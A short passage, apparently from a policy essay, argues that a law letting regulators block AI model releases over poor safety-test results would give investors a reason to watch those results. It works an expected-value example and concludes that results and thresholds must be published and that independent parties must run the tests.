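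Such a law would also give investors a reason to read safety measures, much as Solvency II gives shareholders a reason to read the solvency ratio by threatening their dividends. Suppose a blocked release would cost a developer $8 billion, and a worse test result raised the chance of a block from 5% to 20%. The result would reduce the company's expected value by

(0.20 − 0.05) × $8 billion = $1.2 billion

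Investors could make that calculation without putting a price on a death or estimating the chance of a pandemic. They would need to know the test result and the level at which the regulator would act, so the law would have to require that both be published. The developer would have a $1.2 billion incentive to get a better result, so someone else would have to run the test.
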